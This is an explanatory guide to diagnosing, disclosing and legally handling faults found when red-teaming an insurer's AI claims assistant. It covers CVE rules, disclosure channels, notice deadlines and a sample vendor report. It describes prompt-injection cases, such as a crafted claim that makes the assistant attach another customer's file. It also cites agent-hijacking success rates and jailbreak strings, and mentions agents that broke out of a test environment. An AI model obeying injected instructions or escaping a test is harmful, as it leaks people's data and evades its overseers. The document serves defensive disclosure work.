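In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. Suppose the crafted claim contained an instruction to attach another policyholder's file to the reply, and the assistant did so. The model treated the claimant's text as an instruction. The agent library passed the request on without human approval. The connector returned the file because the insurer had given the assistant an account that can read every file. Changing any one of these could have prevented the leak, yet each part may have worked as its makers intended.

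Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* lists the model's weights, the retrieval process, the tool-calling logic, the dataset and the hosting settings as possible sources of such a fault. Changing one layer at a time still helps, although it produces a list of contributing causes instead of a single one. If testers replace the model with a script that sends the same request and the connector returns the file, the account's permissions are too wide regardless of what the model does. The testers then restore the model and limit the account to the claim being handled. If the connector enforces that limit, the insurer has a fix that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

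Swapping the model is less informative. If the attack works 3 times in 20 on one model and once in 20 on another, the difference could easily be due to chance, and even a real difference might disappear with the next update.

The insurer should therefore narrow the permissions first, whoever is to blame. If the library's maintainers promise that it asks a person before each file request and it didn't, they still have an ordinary bug to fix. So does the connector's vendor if the connector failed to apply the account's limits. The model's developer should hear about any attack that works reliably on the current version, because the developer can train the model against that attack, even if this can't rule out the next one.

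An agent library can also have serious faults of its own. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* that flaws in AWS's library could let attackers run commands in AI sandboxes and reach AWS credentials. A customer can't prevent such flaws, but it decides what those credentials can access.

### The same behaviour in several vendors' models

Suppose a string of nonsense characters makes the assistant's model ignore its restrictions. The testers try the string on the same model without the insurer's instructions, then on two other developers' models, using accounts whose terms allow such testing. If the string works on all three, the insurer's instructions aren't the cause, and changing supplier probably won't help.

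When models from different developers share a weakness, the developers may have trained on similar material or started from the same open weights, or the weakness may be common to language models in general. Testers can rarely tell which from outside, but they don't need to, because each developer has to repair its own model whatever the cause.

The CVE rules are clearer for ordinary software than for AI models. Products share one CVE number if they share the vulnerable code and should get separate numbers otherwise. The rules don't specify whether shared model weights count as shared code.

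### A fault in a shared protocol

A protocol is a written specification, so testers can't attack it directly. They have to compare programs that different people wrote to follow it. If one program follows the specification and is safe, the others could have been written safely too, so the fault is in the vulnerable programs. If every program that follows it faithfully is vulnerable, the specification is at fault. The CVE Program uses the same principle to number vulnerabilities. Each vulnerable program gets its own number if there is a secure way to use the specification, and all of them share one number if there isn't. If the numbering authority is unsure, it should assign separate numbers.

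The most important protocol for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI assistants to other software. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. A connector that follows the standard is called an MCP server.

*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported on 25 November that the company Alt Security had found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built on MCP. The five it had made public all had fixes, but many of the dozens it had reported privately did not.

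The article describes five faults:

- One in AWS's API MCP Server let the researchers bypass some authentication checks and carry out unauthorised operations in a test account.
- Three in a tool that links assistants to software repositories could expose source code and login details, depending on how the customer had deployed it.
- One in Ruflo, an open-source AI platform, could expose private networks under certain settings.

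AWS confirmed its fault in a bulletin on 27 October, told users to upgrade and thanked the researcher, Yuval Elbar, making this the best-supported finding. Outsiders can't check the count of "dozens" until the private reports become public, which is normal in coordinated disclosure. At least four of the five described faults also depended on how the customer had set up the software, so a client can't tell whether it is exposed without checking its own installation.

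The headline misleadingly places the flaws in "Anthropic tech". The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's systems, and Alt Security's co-founder Noa Hen attributed the flaws mainly to how developers had implemented MCP. She didn't blame any one company or laboratory, and she praised Anthropic for handing the protocol to an independent foundation.

Researchers at another company, OX Security, put more of the blame on MCP itself. In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they describe a flaw that let them run commands on six companies' live services. They went through more than 30 disclosure processes, which produced ten CVEs. The CVE rules would call for separate numbers for separate products if a secure way of using MCP exists, or if nobody is sure. These CVEs don't settle the argument, but the record so far fits Hen's account somewhat better.

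Whether a fault lies in the protocol or its implementation can also depend on the protocol's version. A large revision of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. Before the release, SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), relaying an analysis by the internet company Akamai, reported that the revision would remove several risks from the protocol and require a stronger login standard, OAuth 2.1, but would leave more of the security work to developers. For example, the client's side now holds information about the state of a task, and an attacker who alters it might reach data without authorisation. Kale, who builds systems on MCP, likewise argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines they run. Testers should therefore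 record which version of the protocol a connector uses, because a missing check could be the specification's fault in one version and the connector's in the next.

### What qualifies for a CVE identifier

Organisations called CVE numbering authorities issue CVE numbers. Many are vendors that number faults in their own products, and the authority closest to the product gets the first chance to assign a number. It should do so if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the product is within its remit, and the fault is public or soon will be, even if no fix exists. If a vendor with this role finds that the fault is in a component from another supplier with the same role, it must notify that supplier and let it assign the number.

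The connector fault would qualify for a CVE ID, even if the vendor offers the connector only as a hosted service. The insurer's mistake with the broker's folder would not qualify. A fault in the assistant that the insurer wrote for its own staff would not qualify either, because the CVE rules advise against assigning IDs to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. If the vendor denies that an unpublished vulnerability exists, the testers or the insurer can use the CVE Program's dispute procedure.

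An authority that assigns CVEs may not base its decision solely on the fact that a product uses AI. There is no separate rule for model behaviour, so the general requirement applies that a vulnerability must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. An assistant that recommends lower settlements for claimants with foreign names has a serious flaw, but probably not one that would get a CVE.

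Under another rule, clarified in August, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. The rule doesn't mention AI filters, but it seems to cover many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model round its restrictions). If an authority still can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign a number.

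So far, most AI-related CVE records describe fairly ordinary software faults. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% of them, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI, and two thirds of those were traditional vulnerabilities. Prompt injection does get CVE numbers when it affects a product. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page for that weakness lists 32 records. This fits the view of the CVE Program's AI working group, which told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

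### Why vendors exclude some AI flaws, and what researchers object to

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the vendors' case in the most detail. It compares a model to a database. If a website passes raw queries to its database and an attacker uses them to extract data, the website is at fault, because the database worked as designed. By the same argument, a model that follows a hostile prompt is treating it like any other prompt, and the application should have controlled access or caught the attack.

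NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is particular to this model, so that an identifying number would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. The one exception it allows is a model with a back door planted through poisoned training data, because people can track those specific weights.

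Reporting programmes make similar distinctions. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. OpenAI has one form for vulnerabilities and another for harmful content, and some flaws could go to either. Vendors also reject reports about ordinary software by saying it works as designed. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* covers three faults in AI tools. Two received CVEs, but Microsoft rejected the third as working as intended.

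Not all critics want a CVE for every jailbreak. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* accepts that attacks such as poisoning fall outside the CVE system, and concludes that the arrangements for sharing vulnerability information need updating. Zafran argues that faults without identifiers take longer to fix. Both companies sell security products, but the complaint is reasonable, because many security teams use CVE numbers to decide what to repair. Longpre and colleagues add that a programme's scope is often unclear even after a careful reading of its documentation. They think confusion over where to report contributes to a poor reporting culture, in which many people post jailbreaks on social media.

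NVIDIA is right that a number meaning "language models can be tricked" would help nobody. Its argument is weaker when a behaviour affects one version of a model and the developer has fixed it in the next. People still running the old version need to know about it, particularly if they downloaded the weights and have to replace them themselves. A number would be useful in that case, judged by NVIDIA's own second question.

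A rejection from a reward programme means only that the programme will not handle the insurer's report. The model's developer may still have duties under its contract, and the insurer can send the same finding to its account manager.

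## Who should tell the vendor, and what should the report contain?

On Tuesday afternoon the insurer's incident lead told the connector's vendor that a written report would follow. The insurer can send that report as a customer, the red team can send it with the insurer's consent, or a coordinator can send it on behalf of either.

| Who sends it | Advantages | Risks | Usual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
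| The client, as a customer | Has a contract, knows its own settings, can let the vendor search its account | May delay, play the fault down or lose technical detail | The testers write the technical part and answer questions |
| The red team | Can explain and demonstrate the fault, and has practice at reporting | May reveal the client or break the contract | The client's written consent to the content and timing |
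| A coordinator | Has contacts at many vendors, can withhold the reporter's name | Has limited capacity, and one more party knows the secret | A silent vendor, several vendors, a very serious fault, or a reporter who wants anonymity |

For a fault in one commercial product, the arrangement in the model contract usually works best, where the client reports the fault and the testers supply the technical details. A vendor will find a paying customer harder to ignore than a stranger. The insurer should write to the security contact it listed before the test, because a support desk may read "the assistant returned the wrong file" as a question about settings and close the case.

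The client loses most of this advantage with open-source code because it has no contract with the maintainers. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* notes that groups of one or two people, often volunteers, develop most open-source code. A tester who can point to the faulty lines and offer a patch helps them more than a customer who complains.

Vendors' reward programmes are a poor channel for commissioned work. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers in its programme to get its written permission before telling a third party that a fault even exists. As with HiddenLayer's notice period, a hired team can't keep to this rule, and neither can an insurer that may have to warn the firm whose file leaked.

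CERT/CC's *Reporter Vulnerability Response Process* recommends trying the vendor first in most cases. It suggests involving a coordinator if, among other things, the vendor has been silent for about two weeks or the fault affects several vendors. How much a coordinator can help depends on how the fix will spread. If the fault is in an agent library, the maintainers fix it once and everyone who builds on the library installs the new version. If it is in a protocol, each vendor has to change its own program, and a red team will struggle to find and persuade them all. But CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* warns that coordinators have to choose which cases they take, so reporting to one doesn't guarantee that anyone will act.

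### How OpenAI reports faults in other companies' software

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is a useful model for clients, because it covers faults that OpenAI finds while evaluating software that vendors supply to it. The process runs as follows:

1. Staff validate the finding. They check that it affects security and collect the affected versions, the impact and the steps to reproduce it, with a proof of concept where possible.
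2. A security engineer reviews the report for accuracy and quality. If an engineer found the fault, a second engineer does the review. If an automated system found it, a human engineer still has to check it.
3. A programme manager handles the contact with the vendor and keeps the records.
4. OpenAI sends the report privately, generally through the vendor's own procedure. It prefers a security email address or GitHub's private reporting, avoids public issue trackers and generally stays out of bug bounties.
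5. A member of the disclosure team checks whether OpenAI itself uses the affected product, and brings in other teams if it does.
6. OpenAI may go further without the vendor's consent, either to bodies such as CISA and national response teams or to the public. Its grounds for going public include credible evidence of attacks, a vendor that it can't reach or that is unlikely to act, a legal duty, and the need to protect users or other people.

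The second review is the step most worth copying, because the people who receive reports are overloaded. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped taking product reports through that programme after a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions. Google had already warned about hallucinated bugs in March, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026).

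Valid reports pile up too. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, all after human review, and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the unpatched ones had probably been reported too recently for a fix, but a small project that receives a dozen reports at once clearly has to leave some waiting.

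A vendor can choose to do more of the checking itself. Three researchers at Anthropic validated their first Firefox fault, then reported it with a proposed patch. After a few more such reports, Mozilla encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each finding. Reporters should wait for a similar invitation before sending unvalidated findings in bulk.

The fifth step is easy to forget. The insurer has disconnected the connector from the claims assistant, but another department may have bought the same product.

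OpenAI's policy has no step for getting a client's consent, since OpenAI is normally both client and tester. OpenAI can also deviate from the policy, which gives nobody else any rights. That may suit a company that makes its own decisions, but a client and a red team need terms each can hold the other to.

### What to put in

CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* warns that vendors may delay or reject a report with too little detail. Its list of contents is close to those from OpenSSF and from Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Mindgard is a company that red-teams AI systems). Adapted for a system like the insurer's, the list would be:

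- the component and its exact version, and the model, its version and how the client reaches it
- what an attacker could do, to whom, and what access they would need
- how the testers found the fault, and with which tools
- steps to reproduce it, including any settings that differ from the defaults
- a minimal proof of concept that uses invented data
- the number of attempts and successes, if the behaviour varies
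- a suggested fix, or a measure that would help in the meantime
- whether anyone seems to be exploiting the fault, who else knows, and any date on which the reporter plans to publish

Reporters should include their publication plans even if nobody asks for them. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know these plans to decide what to handle first, but of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about them.

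OpenSSF advises holding back the proof of concept until there is a secure channel. The first message only needs to say that the fault is serious and ask how to send the details. Praetorian, a security testing firm, emails the description unencrypted if the vendor hasn't replied about a secure channel within seven days. That seems unwise for a fault that leaks other people's files, since the reporter could telephone the vendor or ask a coordinator for help instead.

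Suggesting a fix is harder for a model than for a connector. Mindgard accepts filters, stricter instructions or a change to document retrieval as a fix, but may not accept a fix that fails when the attack is simply reworded. A report on a prompt injection should therefore include several wordings of the attack, so the vendor can test its fix against them.

### Reporting success rates

If the testers' prompt injection worked in 3 of 20 trials, they should write "3 of 20" rather than "15%", because a result from so few trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

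Even a 15% success rate is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. Someone who submits 25 such claims has a 98% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Yet OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hijacked agents in its Safety Bug Bounty only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. That threshold keeps the number of reports down, but a client with a less reliable attack should still report it through another channel.

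A vendor also needs the success rate for each harmful action, because some actions do far more damage than others and an average can hide which ones succeed. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests by a US government centre on an agent that ran on a 2024 version of Claude. Hidden instructions tried to make the agent do five harmful things, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting files. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, and the second figure would be close to 100%. Some attacks must therefore have worked nearly every time and others hardly ever.

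A low success rate with the first wording of an attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for a particular model, the best success rate rose from 11% to 81%. Current models will give different figures, but testers should still state whether they tailored the attack to the model or used a standard one.

### What to take out

The person who receives the report will probably forward it to engineers, and perhaps to a coordinator or to the supplier of a faulty part. OpenAI, for instance, treats reports that it receives as confidential but may share them with "relevant partners". The testers should therefore remove four kinds of material:

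- The client's name, which may also appear in screenshots, email addresses, file properties and the assistant's own instructions.
- The client's data, and above all the stranger's medical invoice.
- Passwords and access tokens, which are easy to miss in a request copied from a log.
- Unrelated findings, such as a weakness in the insurer's own login page or in another vendor's product.

If the insurer reports as a customer, the vendor has to know which account to search for, so the insurer can put the account name and request references in a separate cover note for the vendor's incident team. OpenSSF suggests writing the first report so that it can later serve as the public advisory. This saves work and helps the insurer decide what to leave out of the report, since anything it would not want published belongs in the cover note.

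### A sample report

The insurer could send the following report on Wednesday evening, before the vendor has tried simultaneous requests. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, asks people in its ethics code to label hypotheses as hypotheses, so the report separates what the testers saw from their guess about the cause.

> Subject: Security report 17
>
> Component: Document connector, version 4.2, on your live service. We attach the non-default settings and the versions of the model and agent library.
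>
> Impact: A request from one customer can return part of another customer's document, which may include medical details. We do not know whether an attacker can choose the document.
>
> What we saw: The connector returned another customer's document at 14:05 on Tuesday, after a tester submitted a crafted claim. Logs show an earlier case nine days before, after an ordinary claim. You told us that another customer had requested a file within the same second both times.
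>
> Trials: We saw no leaks in 14 attempts on the copy you provided, but we did not try simultaneous requests. We have no reliable rate for the live service.
>
> Possible cause (hypothesis): The connector confuses two requests that arrive together.
>
> Steps to try: Create two customers with invented files. Have both request a file at the same moment, and repeat. Check who owns each file returned. The attached script sends the first customer's request without the model.
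>
> Suggested fix: Check that a file belongs to the requesting customer before returning it.
>
> Exploitation: We know of none.
>
> Who knows: Your customer, its testers and you. We have published nothing.
>
> Please confirm receipt and tell us how you will warn other customers.

The last request matters for a hosted service because the vendor can fix its own servers without any customer noticing, and there may be no public record of the fix. OpenAI, for example, generally doesn't reserve a CVE number for a fault on its own servers.

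### Two attempts to improve the channels for AI flaws

A report this specific suits a single software vendor. A flaw in how several developers' models behave is harder to report, and two related projects have tried to make reporting easier.

Because a flaw in one AI model may carry over to others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed a standard form for flaw reports, clear rules of engagement with a safe harbour, and a central hub to collect reports and pass them on. It also named terms of service that deter researchers, including bans on reverse engineering and automated data collection. The paper drew on discussions that included a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. Cohen and Sherrets, who co-wrote it with specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, describe it in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

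FLARE-AI is an attempt to build much of this. Longpre and colleagues first compared the 12 existing systems field by field. Only 3 accept anonymous reports, while 9 have some route to publication. The team then showed prototypes to their experts between June and August 2025, and red teamers used the prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. The team saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

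The experts disagreed about length. People who file reports wanted few questions, and people who receive them wanted plenty of detail. FLARE-AI's form has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all, and it chooses which to show from the answers to three opening questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If so, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be a crime.

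The reporter can download the finished report without leaving a copy on the server, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can load it into their own systems.

People can still give imprecise answers on a better form. In the FLARE-AI paper's sample report, a researcher has extracted part of a model's weights. The report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description gives full results for two other models, ada and babbage.

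FLARE-AI would work well for reporting the string of nonsense characters that got past three developers' restrictions, because each developer needs the same report. It is less useful for the connector, because Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through the AI supply chain to future work. They also have not measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. If the insurer did use the form, it should send the report only to the vendor. Reporting an unfixed fault to a dozen recipients would make a leak more likely without helping anyone fix it.

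### When the client forbids the report

Suppose the insurer had disabled the connector on Tuesday and then ordered the testers not to tell the vendor anything, because it feared a claim from the firm whose file leaked.

There are arguments for the insurer's position. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities*, a 2007 post to a mailing list for penetration testers, the IT contractor anjiTech Data Solutions argued that clients hire testers to test, not to tell anyone else the results. It expected that a tester who disclosed results without a contractual right to do so would lose the lawsuit. But the post was about publishing a fault, which is a far bigger step than writing privately to the vendor. A better argument is that clients who can't rely on their testers' silence will keep them away from sensitive components, so testers will find fewer faults.

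But the vendor's other customers also have a stake, and they never agreed to the insurer's contract. Leaving the insurer's name out of the report would do little to protect the insurer, because the vendor set up the test accounts and could probably guess the source. The testers should also reread the vendor's consent letter, which may require them to share any fault they find.

The customers' safety seems the more important interest when the fault is severe and only the vendor can fix it. If the contract gives the testers no right to report, that is a good reason for them to press the insurer hard, but it doesn't by itself entitle them to break the contract.

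Professional codes give testers some support but no clear permission to tell a vendor. Under the code of ACM (2018), a society of computing professionals, members must report signs of risks that might cause harm, and may have to "blow the whistle" if leaders don't act. They must also keep client data confidential unless it is evidence of a breach of the law, of an organisation's rules or of the code itself, and then reveal it only to "appropriate authorities". These would include a regulator but probably not a software vendor. Members should consider challenging a rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept the consequences if they break it.

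FIRST likewise lists a duty to inform and a duty of confidentiality. If a team member can't keep information confidential, they should tell the information's owner immediately. If no choice satisfies every duty, they should pick the one that does the least damage to the code of ethics, and may have to go ahead "under protest". CERT/CC knows of no requirement for finders to report to vendors, but it doesn't usually recommend silence.

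Most testing firms leave the decision largely to the client. Praetorian will not pursue a fault from paid work without the client's express permission. Under its *Disclosure policy*, Fluid Attacks first tells only the customer, then asks for consent if the fault is in a third-party product. MDSec agrees a course of action with the client, and Pentest coordinates its report to the vendor with the client. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, IOActive treats the finding as the client's property and reports it on the client's behalf. Mindgard's policy is to follow the contract.

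NCC Group's *Global Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2025) is the exception, because it lets the firm tell a vendor about a critical fault found in paid work if this would prevent harm to other users and is in the public interest. The firm reveals only that the vulnerability exists, and nothing that could identify the client. This is the fairest of these rules, as long as the client knows about it before signing, but a vendor may not take such a bare report seriously.

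A tester at a firm without this rule can still ask why the client refuses and offer whatever would meet the objection, such as a short delay, a report that doesn't name the client, or a coordinator to deliver it. The tester can also point out that only the vendor can repair the connector, so if the insurer stays silent, it will never be able to use the connector safely again. If the project manager still refuses, the red team's own management should write to the insurer's senior manager and lawyers, describe the risk to other customers and ask for a written decision.

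If the client still refuses, the testers need their own lawyer. The contract may let them report after a fixed period, or the law may protect a disclosure to a regulator. For an open-source component, the lawyer may advise that the testers can study the public code afresh and report what they find, though the client could argue that they knew where to look. CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports, but an anonymous report can still breach the contract, even if the breach is harder to prove. The testing firm can also finish the work, record its objection and refuse further work from that client.

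Publishing the fault would be the worst choice, because attackers would hear of it at the same time as the vendor.

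## What must the client's legal and compliance staff decide?

The insurer's lawyers heard about the leak at 15:00 on Tuesday, 55 minutes after the tester saw it. They need to find out whether the testers had permission, whether personal data got out, and whether anyone is exploiting the fault. They also need to determine which contracts require the insurer to give notice, which regulators it must tell, and who may speak for it. They have to start before they have all the facts, because some deadlines run from the moment a company learns of an incident.

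The answers depend on where the parties and their systems are. Suppose the insurer is an Irish company whose American parent is listed in New York. The testers work from London, and the connector runs on servers in the US.

### Did the testers have permission?

The lawyers should compare the vendor's consent letter with the testers' log. In the example, the vendor agreed to attacks through two accounts filled with invented claims. That consent covers the crafted document but not looking at a real patient's invoice.

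UK law applies because the testers were in London. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is an offence to make a computer perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 17 treats access as unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control "access of the kind in question" or has consent from someone who is. Consent to open one kind of file therefore does not cover another. In 1999 the House of Lords held that an American Express employee who could open the accounts assigned to her had no authority to open others.

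The tester who saw the invoice probably committed no offence, because the vendor had consented to what she was trying to do and she didn't know that a real file would come back. If she had sent the document again to see what else came out, a prosecutor could argue that she now knew it could return real files. She couldn't defend herself by saying that a model made the request, because she would still have caused the computer to act.

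Two other offences matter to red teams. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, including reckless ones, and carries up to ten years in prison. The operators of an AI agent that floods a vendor's server without permission could be committing this offence. Section 3A covers supplying a program believing it is likely to be used for an offence, which is another reason to send a proof of concept only to people who need it.

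The UK has no specific defence for good-faith security research. The government has promised one, and Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported in May 2026 that it would be in that bill. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* quoted people briefed on the plan as saying that most researchers would be no better off. According to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), the proposal reported in May covered only accredited British nationals who scan internet-facing systems and stop once they find a flaw. The government has not yet published the bill. A hired team would gain little from such a defence and should rely on written consent instead.

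US law applies because of the servers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access "without authorization" and access that "exceeds authorized access". Under a charging policy in force since May 2022, which the US Department of Justice sets out in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. The research must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw, and the researcher must try to avoid harm. The results must also be used primarily to make that class of product, or its users, safer. This last condition gives the insurer a reason of its own to report the fault, because concealing it would make it harder for the insurer's testers to show good faith.

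The policy offers only limited protection because it gives defendants no enforceable rights, does not bind state prosecutors, and does not stop a vendor from suing. Prosecutors may still, for example, charge a person who is allowed to use only their own account on a shared service but opens someone else's, which closely resembles the connector case. As in the UK, the prosecutor would have to prove that the person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

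### What vendors' terms of service change

Many vendors' terms forbid security testing. Under the US policy, breaking the terms of a web service open to the public is not enough for a charge. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* links this part of the policy to *Van Buren v. United States*, the 2021 Supreme Court decision that narrowed the statute. Prosecutors may still bring charges based on terms that bar a person from particular files in all circumstances.

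If the vendor writes to the testers and clearly tells them to stop, the US Department of Justice treats any further access as unauthorised once the testers have received and understood the message. They should therefore stop, even if they think the vendor is wrong.

The UK statute has no exception for terms of service. A ban on testing is at least evidence that the vendor does not consent, so testers in London should treat it as a refusal unless they have a letter or a safe harbour that overrides it. In either country the vendor can also close the account or sue for breach of contract.

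If the log shows that the testers went beyond their permission, they need their own lawyer. The insurer's lawyers act for the insurer, which may want to blame the testers.

### Did personal data get out?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach to include accidental disclosure, so a breach can occur without an attacker.

The GDPR gives the main reporting duty to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must inform the controller of a breach without undue delay. The patient's invoice belongs to another firm, so that firm is the controller and the connector's vendor is its processor. The vendor must therefore tell the firm, which then has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put anybody at risk.

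The insurer doesn't know which firm this is. Unless the vendor has already noticed the leak, the firm and its patient will hear about it only if the insurer tells the vendor.

If the connector gave the insurer another customer's file, it may also have given the insurer's files to other customers. The lawyers should ask the vendor on the first day whether this happened. If it did, the insurer is the controller and the 72-hour reporting deadline applies to it. It doesn't need a full account by then, because the GDPR allows a controller to supply information in stages. It must also keep an internal record of every breach of its own data, even those too small to report.

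### Is anyone exploiting the fault?

Lawyers often receive a message that says only "critical vulnerability in the claims system" and can't tell from it whether any deadline has started. They need to know which of these situations they are in:

- The testers have found a vulnerability, and there is no sign that real data has leaked or that anyone else has used it. Few laws require a notice to a regulator.
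- Real data has leaked, but nobody attacked the system. The earlier leak, nine days before the test, was of this kind, because an ordinary claim set it off. Data protection duties may apply.
- An attacker has used the fault. The vendor may have to report this within 24 hours even if the insurer has lost nothing.

The difference matters most under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Makers must report "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. Freshfields explains that this term requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. The testers had permission and weren't malicious, and the regulation's preamble exempts vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing from mandatory reporting.

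It is unclear whether an AI agent that escapes from a test counts as a malicious actor under this definition. When OpenAI's agents broke out through Artifactory in July 2026, before the reporting duty existed, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A manufacturer may not need to settle the question, because it must also report severe incidents, and the definition of a severe incident doesn't require malice.

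The insurer can answer this question only by searching its own logs and the vendor's. Until that search is complete, the insurer can honestly say only "we have seen no sign of it" and state how far back the search has gone.

### Which contracts require notice?

The insurer may well have more notice duties under its contracts than under statute, and some will be stricter. They are typically in its agreements with brokers, corporate policyholders and reinsurers, its contract with the connector's vendor, and any cyber insurance it has bought for itself. Cyber policies often require the policyholder to give notice as soon as practicable and to get the underwriter's approval before hiring outside investigators. A policyholder that reports late may lose its cover.

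Whether the client must notify a broker usually depends on which events trigger notice under their contract. A broker whose contract promises notice of a "confirmed breach of the broker's data" is not entitled to a call on Tuesday, but one whose contract covers "any actual or suspected security incident" probably is. Some contracts also mention vulnerabilities, so a finding on invented data would be enough to require notice. Before the test, the lawyers should note each contract's trigger, deadline and address for notices, and whether notice by email counts.

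A notice to a business partner should describe what happened to that partner's data and what the insurer has done about it, but not how to trigger the fault. At this stage it can usually refer to "a document service" without naming the product, since a broker can't repair the connector and may use it elsewhere.

Contracts can also help the insurer. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on technology risk in finance, requires financial firms' contracts with technology providers to commit the provider to help during an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance. The insurer can rely on that clause when it asks for the vendor's logs.

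### Which regulators does the insurer have to tell?

Each law applies to particular kinds of organisation, so the insurer and the vendor will often have different duties after the same event. DORA covers all but the smallest insurers. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, does not list insurance among its sectors, but it covers cloud providers and companies that manage other firms' technology, which could include the vendor.

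In the table, a CSIRT is a national team that handles computer security incidents, and ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Law and who it binds | Trigger | Deadline | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, controllers | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness; if the risk is high, affected people without undue delay | Data protection authority; affected people |
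| GDPR, processors | Any personal data breach | Without undue delay | The controller |
| NIS2, organisations in listed sectors | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | National CSIRT or other competent authority |
| DORA, financial firms | A major technology-related incident | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after the second | Financial supervisor |
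| Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers, since 11 September 2026 | An actively exploited vulnerability in the product | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | National CSIRT and ENISA, through one platform; also affected users |
| The same | A severe incident that affects the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | The same |
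| Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers, from 11 December 2027 | Any vulnerability in a component they have built into a product | On identifying it, with no fixed period | Whoever makes or maintains the component |
| US securities rules, listed companies | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | The public, on Form 8-K |
| EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office |
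| EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The AI Office |

NIS2 is a directive, so the binding text is each country's own law. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, also with a 72-hour deadline, and US states have separate breach laws, some written for insurers.

Most of these periods start when the company becomes aware, and that moment can be disputed. Under the GDPR, a company is generally aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has happened. The insurer could argue that it reached that point at 15:00, when the incident lead found that the policy number belonged to none of its customers, but counting from the tester's call at 14:15 is safer. The 72 hours include nights and weekends, so they end at 14:15 on Friday.

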